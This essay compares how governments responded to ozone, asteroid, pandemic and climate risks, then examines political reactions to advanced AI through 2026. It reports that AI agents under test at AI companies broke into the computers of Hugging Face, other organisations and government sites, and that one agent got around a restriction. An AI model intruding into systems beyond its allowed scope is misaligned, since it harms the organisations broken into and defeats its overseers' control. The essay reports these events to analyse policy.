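Of the three views, this record best supports the one that people fail to believe in the danger, or more precisely Fleming's principle that people recognise a danger only when they see a solution. Governments did more once they had a remedy they could afford. But the polls suggest that most people had already recognised the danger, so cheaper solar power seems to have changed what governments were willing to do more than what anyone believed.

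### The cases side by side

The table divides pandemics into three periods because fear changed so much between them. Only the judgements about insecurity for COVID-19 and climate change are based on polls. The others are based on press coverage, budgets and people's memories.

| Case | Uncertainty | Insecurity before the decision | Cost of the remedy | Organised opposition | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
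| **Ozone, 1987** | High | Moderate | Moderate, with substitutes about five years away | Strong in Europe, weaker in the United States after 1986 | Binding cuts, later a phase-out |
| **Asteroids, 1998** | Moderate | Low, with brief scares | Very low | None | A survey that reached its goal late |
| **Pandemics before 2020** | Moderate | Low | Low compared with the damage | Little | Plans and exercises, little money |
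| **Pandemics, spring 2020** | High | Very high | Very high | Weak at first | Lockdowns and trillions in spending |
| **Pandemics since 2022** | Moderate | Low | Low compared with the damage | Growing | An unfinished agreement, and cuts in the United States |
| **Climate change to 2026** | Low about the cause, high about the worst outcomes | Moderate, divided by party | High but falling | Strong | Partial and easily reversed |

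Governments have responded both strongly and weakly under high uncertainty. They did a great deal about ozone and in the spring of 2020, but have done less about the worst climate outcomes, which were at least as uncertain. The cost of acting distinguishes strong responses from weak ones better, with one large exception. In 2020 governments accepted enormous costs to fight a pandemic, though a year earlier they had refused to spend much smaller sums on pandemic risk. This is the strongest support in this comparison for the claim that insecurity drives political action, although by then the virus was a real emergency as well as a frightening one.

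Four dangers are far too few to settle the matter. Even if each of the four possible causes in the table could only be high or low, there would be 16 combinations, but the table has only six rows, three of them about the same danger. The cases also influenced each other. Benedick said that in 1987, while preparing for the last round of ozone talks, he recommended an international panel to assess climate science. Someone who knows that the ozone treaty succeeded may also be too quick to call its remedy affordable. In 1986, European companies were insisting that substitutes would cost too much or didn't exist.

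These are also famous dangers, so each had already attracted some attention. A better test would include dangers that almost nobody fears but that governments could reduce cheaply. A very large volcanic eruption may be one, since it could ruin harvests around the world and better monitoring would cost little. If governments had prepared well for it, that would be stronger evidence against the insecurity claim than anything in the table.

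## Advanced AI: forecasts, incidents and the political response

Experts have disagreed widely for years about how dangerous advanced AI will become. In the summer of 2026, AI systems that companies were testing broke into the computers of real organisations. Experts still disagreed afterwards, but people now had something definite to fear. If uncertainty moves governments to act, they should have acted on AI well before that summer, and the break-ins should have made little difference. If perceived insecurity moves them, they should have done more in the months after the break-ins.

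### A warning with no remedy

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, declared in a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who developed the methods behind modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which were building the technology themselves. The statement included no remedy or deadline.

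The share of Americans who told the Pew Research Center that they felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life had already risen from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. Nothing had gone badly wrong in those eight months, but millions of people had tried ChatGPT, released just before the first survey, and many had read the warnings. It seems people can come to feel less secure about AI without a disaster.

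In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to tell the government when they were training very large models and to share the results of safety tests. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, said that the president had recently watched a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is an AI, and had found "plenty more to worry about". The order was binding, but President Trump revoked it on the day he returned to office in January 2025.

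Forecasts of advanced AI differed. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the median expert on a panel expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, assuming that it arrives this century. The institute defined artificial general intelligence as AI that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. A month earlier Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had estimated a roughly 60% chance that an AI system would build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. These are different events, but a minister who believed Clark would feel much more urgency than one who believed the panel.

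Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. That counts against the argument in *High vs. Low AGI* that abstract threats meet little resistance. A president can reject a forecast even if no experience contradicts it, particularly if accepting it would be expensive.

### Laws that came before the break-ins

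The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the act entered into force in August 2024. In December 2025, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Illinois enacted SB 315 on 6 July 2026, ten days before anyone outside the companies heard about that month's break-in. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law earlier in 2026, although a technology trade group had asked him to veto it.

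Legislators did not need an incident to regulate AI. The European law is the best evidence here that uncertainty can be enough to prompt action, because it regulated a technology whose effects legislators could not predict and which had not yet frightened many voters. Companies also bear most of the cost, as drug manufacturers do when officials require them to test their products. The American state laws are weaker evidence, since about half the public was already worried when legislators passed them.

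Meanwhile, the Trump administration and some members of Congress were trying to limit state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast reports that the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill, that Trump ordered the Justice Department in December to challenge them in court, and that the White House asked Congress in March 2026 for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House proposal of 4 June, which one safety group thought did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

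The administration did take one step towards oversight before the summer's incidents. In June Trump ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine the most capable models before their release. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's briefing *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), he was apparently reacting to the risk that such models could be used for hacking.

### The summer of 2026

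On 16 July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed that someone had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI said the intruders were its own agents (AI programs that carry out tasks with little supervision), whose hacking ability it had been testing. Anthropic reported on 30 July that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* says that OpenAI's agents later entered an Australian government portal and several American government sites, and that similar reports from other laboratories followed.

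These incidents did far less damage than an ordinary flood, but they were sudden and, like the accident at Three Mile Island, suggested that worse could follow. They also provided some evidence about whether a company could keep its agents inside a test, which before July had been partly a matter of opinion.

The table sets each response beside what came before it.

| Date | Response | What came before it | Binding? |
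| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **August 2024** | EU AI Act enters into force | Three years of lawmaking | Yes |
| **December 2025** | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act | Public warnings | Yes, from January 2027 |
| **June 2026** | Trump orders examination of models before release | Concern about hacking | No |
| **6 July 2026** | Illinois enacts SB 315 | Public warnings | Yes |
| **23 July 2026** | Two House members introduce the AI Kill Switch Act | OpenAI's disclosure two days earlier | No, still in committee |
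| **August 2026** | OpenAI and Anthropic announce pauses in some training | Their own incidents | No, the companies chose to pause |
| **25 September 2026** | The US and China announce an AI dialogue and incident channel | The incidents and calls for regulation | No |
| **29 September 2026** | Six companies and Trump sign an accord | The incidents and calls for regulation | No |
| **16 November 2026** | The US tightens limits on China's access to AI chips | A spy scandal at Nvidia | Yes |

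Some of the political action that followed OpenAI's disclosure in July was not a response to it. An official confirmed on 30 September that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the large AI companies, but Axios reported that the investigation had begun before the disclosure. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill on the most capable models, appeared on 23 July but grew out of the June draft.

Even the AI Kill Switch Act fits the events less well than its timing suggests. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The Hugging Face break-in began inside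 a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. The sponsors may have written most of the bill before the break-in and then used the event to draw attention to it, as supporters of a policy often do after a focusing event.

### The companies stop first

The most costly early responses came from the AI companies. OpenAI said on 18 August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic said on 31 August that it had paused some training for several weeks. (Employees of AI companies had published a letter on 28 July.) In late September, OpenAI paused most other work with its most capable models after an agent got around another restriction. Pointer (2026) reports in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* that OpenAI also cancelled the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns and postponed its plan to sell shares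 to the public that year.

Uncertainty explains these pauses fairly well. Engineers had discovered that their controls didn't work, did not know what else might fail, and stopped to find out, though no law required it. But a company whose product has broken into another company's computers also has reason to fear lawsuits and new legislation. DuPont had a similar motive for supporting limits on CFCs. Internal messages from July and August might show which worry came first.

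On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of development, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic immediately committed to the outside evaluators, but industry coordination required other companies to take part.

### An accord without a law

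On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence). The companies promised internal controls to stop their models from entering other people's systems, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the rest. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord appoints no common auditor and sets no single testing method. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a passage saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

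The accord's promise about entering other systems is clearly a response to the summer's break-ins, but they did not make the president willing to impose anything. Days before the accord, he had said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Crowell & Moring observe that the White House seemed to move towards lighter regulation while concern about safety was still rising.

The accord avoids emergency measures, but it isn't the conventional policymaking that *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* recommends, since no legislature voted on it and no court can enforce it. In October 2026, Lee and Hedlin pointed out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government, and neither does the accord. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre had a budget of $15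 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British equivalent.

Trump also announced a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal policy and report on risks and opportunities within 120 days. Lee and Hedlin stress that it is not a regulator. Asking for a report requires very little of a government, as do most responses to uncertainty.

By 4 December the accord was still voluntary and Congress had not agreed on what a federal law should contain, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

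### How frightened people were

Several pollsters questioned Americans after the break-ins but before the accord, so their fear does not have to be inferred from the policy that followed. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a survey of 2,051 adults, conducted from 16 to 18 September, in which most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an Associated Press and NORC poll, conducted from 24 to 28 September, in which 64% said AI was developing too fast and about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

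A rise in concern since the spring is harder to show. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll from 18 to 21 September, claims one in its headline. Pew's measure had stayed at about 50% from 2023 to 2025, so a quick rise in 2026 would suggest that something new was frightening people. But that need not have been the break-ins, since people were also worried about their jobs and about the data centres that companies were building near their homes. To isolate the effect of the break-ins, a pollster would need to have asked the same question in early July and again in August.

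The answers also depend on whether pollsters ask how concerned people are or how high they think the risk is. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. In the October poll by ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos, only 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, while 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems and 65% saw a high risk to many jobs. These results don't conflict, because people can be concerned about a danger they think is unlikely. But they suggest that far more people felt threatened by hacking and unemployment than by extinction, the catastrophe in the 2023 statement.

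Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the *Los Angeles Times* that his greatest worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also mentioned the *Terminator* films and said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." Schuman and his colleagues described Americans who felt similarly powerless about nuclear war.

Party made a difference too. In the YouGov poll, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans, so a Republican president had less to fear from the most worried voters. This is only a partial explanation, because 54% of Republicans in the Associated Press poll thought AI was developing too fast.

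### Fear of falling behind

Respondents to the same polls also worried about falling behind China, which is a reason to develop AI faster. Most people in the CBS survey wanted AI development to slow down, but most also thought that the United States must develop it faster than China. In the Associated Press poll, slightly under half said that competing with China was highly important, far fewer than said so about human control. Trump gave competition with China much more weight than respondents did, and used it as his main argument against slowing down.

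An example with invented numbers shows how the two fears interact. Suppose a government counts a catastrophe as a loss of 1,000 and a lead over its rival as worth 50. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both countries race, 9% if only one does, and 2% if both pause.

| | Expected loss from catastrophe | Gain or loss of position | Total expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Both race** | 100 | 0 | 100 |
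| **It pauses and the rival races** | 90 | 50 lost | 140 |
| **It races and the rival pauses** | 90 | 50 gained | 40 |
| **Both pause** | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The government does better to race if it expects its rival to race, because 100 is less than 140, and to pause if it expects its rival to pause, because 20 is less than 40. This is a coordination game, like the one in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment with a known threshold, and two governments that trust each other can both keep pausing.

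Suppose a scandal makes the rival look more dangerous, so the lead seems worth 80 instead of 50. Racing while the rival pauses now has an expected loss of 10, compared with 20 if both pause. Each government therefore prefers to race whatever the other does, although neither fears the catastrophe any less. The agreement breaks down once the lead is worth more than 70. If the catastrophe came to seem twice as bad, that limit would rise to 140 and a joint pause would make sense again.

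A government that becomes more frightened may therefore speed up or slow down AI development, depending on which fear has grown more. Sears made a similar argument about the great powers. Companies face a similar problem, because a laboratory that pauses alone loses customers and staff to its competitors without removing the danger those competitors pose.

Some officials treat the danger of AI as a reason to move faster. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 20 November that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

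### What Washington and Beijing agreed

In September the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for telling each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two official statements, which are almost identical except that the American one includes the term "super intelligence". Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

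Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human involved. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a broader agreement on "minimum guardrails", but that phrase could cover almost anything. According to Veja, Xi called at the summit for keeping AI under human control, while Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of it.

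Both agreements leave each country free to build whatever it likes, so a government can promise to report accidents or keep officers in charge of weapons without worrying much about falling behind other countries.

China has gone further at home. Lee and Hedlin write that its internet regulator recently required safety testing, ways of tracing models, and protection against loss of control. A government can evidently impose such rules without facing frightened voters. China's leaders may have been frightened themselves, but any evidence of that is in archives closed to outsiders.

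### A binding rule in eighteen days

The only new binding federal measure in the table came from a different scare. On 29 October *The New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials believed a woman close to Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was working for Chinese intelligence. Huang later admitted to an affair with her. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips through data centres abroad. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the sequence.

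That took 18 days. The break-in at Hugging Face had been public for 141 days when the Associated Press reported in December that Congress was still looking for a consensus. Fear of China therefore seems to move the American government much faster than fear of AI.

But it exaggerates the difference. The Commerce Department already controlled chip exports and could close a loophole by itself, whereas most of the proposed safety rules need an act of Congress. Officials had probably been working on the rule before the scandal broke. Fear of China had not always led to restrictions. Lau and colleagues report that by May the department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 American chips to Chinese buyers, though none had yet shipped. Nvidia had lobbied for such sales for months.

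In the midterm elections of 3 November, voters also acted directly, passing more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). People can see a data centre and a local government can refuse it, so residents who felt threatened had an obvious remedy. Bauman would probably have said that voters had attached their larger worries about AI to data centres. But data centres use a great deal of electricity and water, and people may simply have been worried about their bills.

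### After the midterms

The break-ins may have influenced Congress indirectly, through the election. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. The question combined the two, so it can't show how many voters were thinking about AI escaping control. Democrats won both chambers and will take over in January 2027.

Their proposals have already become stricter. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that the bill senators were negotiating in September would also have overridden state AI laws. On 19 November Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act's Democratic sponsor, published an outline of a new version that would let stronger state laws stand. The original would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers. It had appeared a week after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in,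 and the stronger version came 16 days after the election. The election seems to have changed what Trahan thought she could pass more than the break-in did.

Senator Bernie Sanders wants AI development treated as a national emergency and has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence. A new group called Irreplaceable is spending more than $1 million on a campaign to halt the development of the most advanced models. It based the campaign on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s.

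Trump can veto any bill. If every member votes, overriding him takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Lau and colleagues count at least 259 Democrats in the new House and 56 in the Senate, so up to 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators would have to join them.
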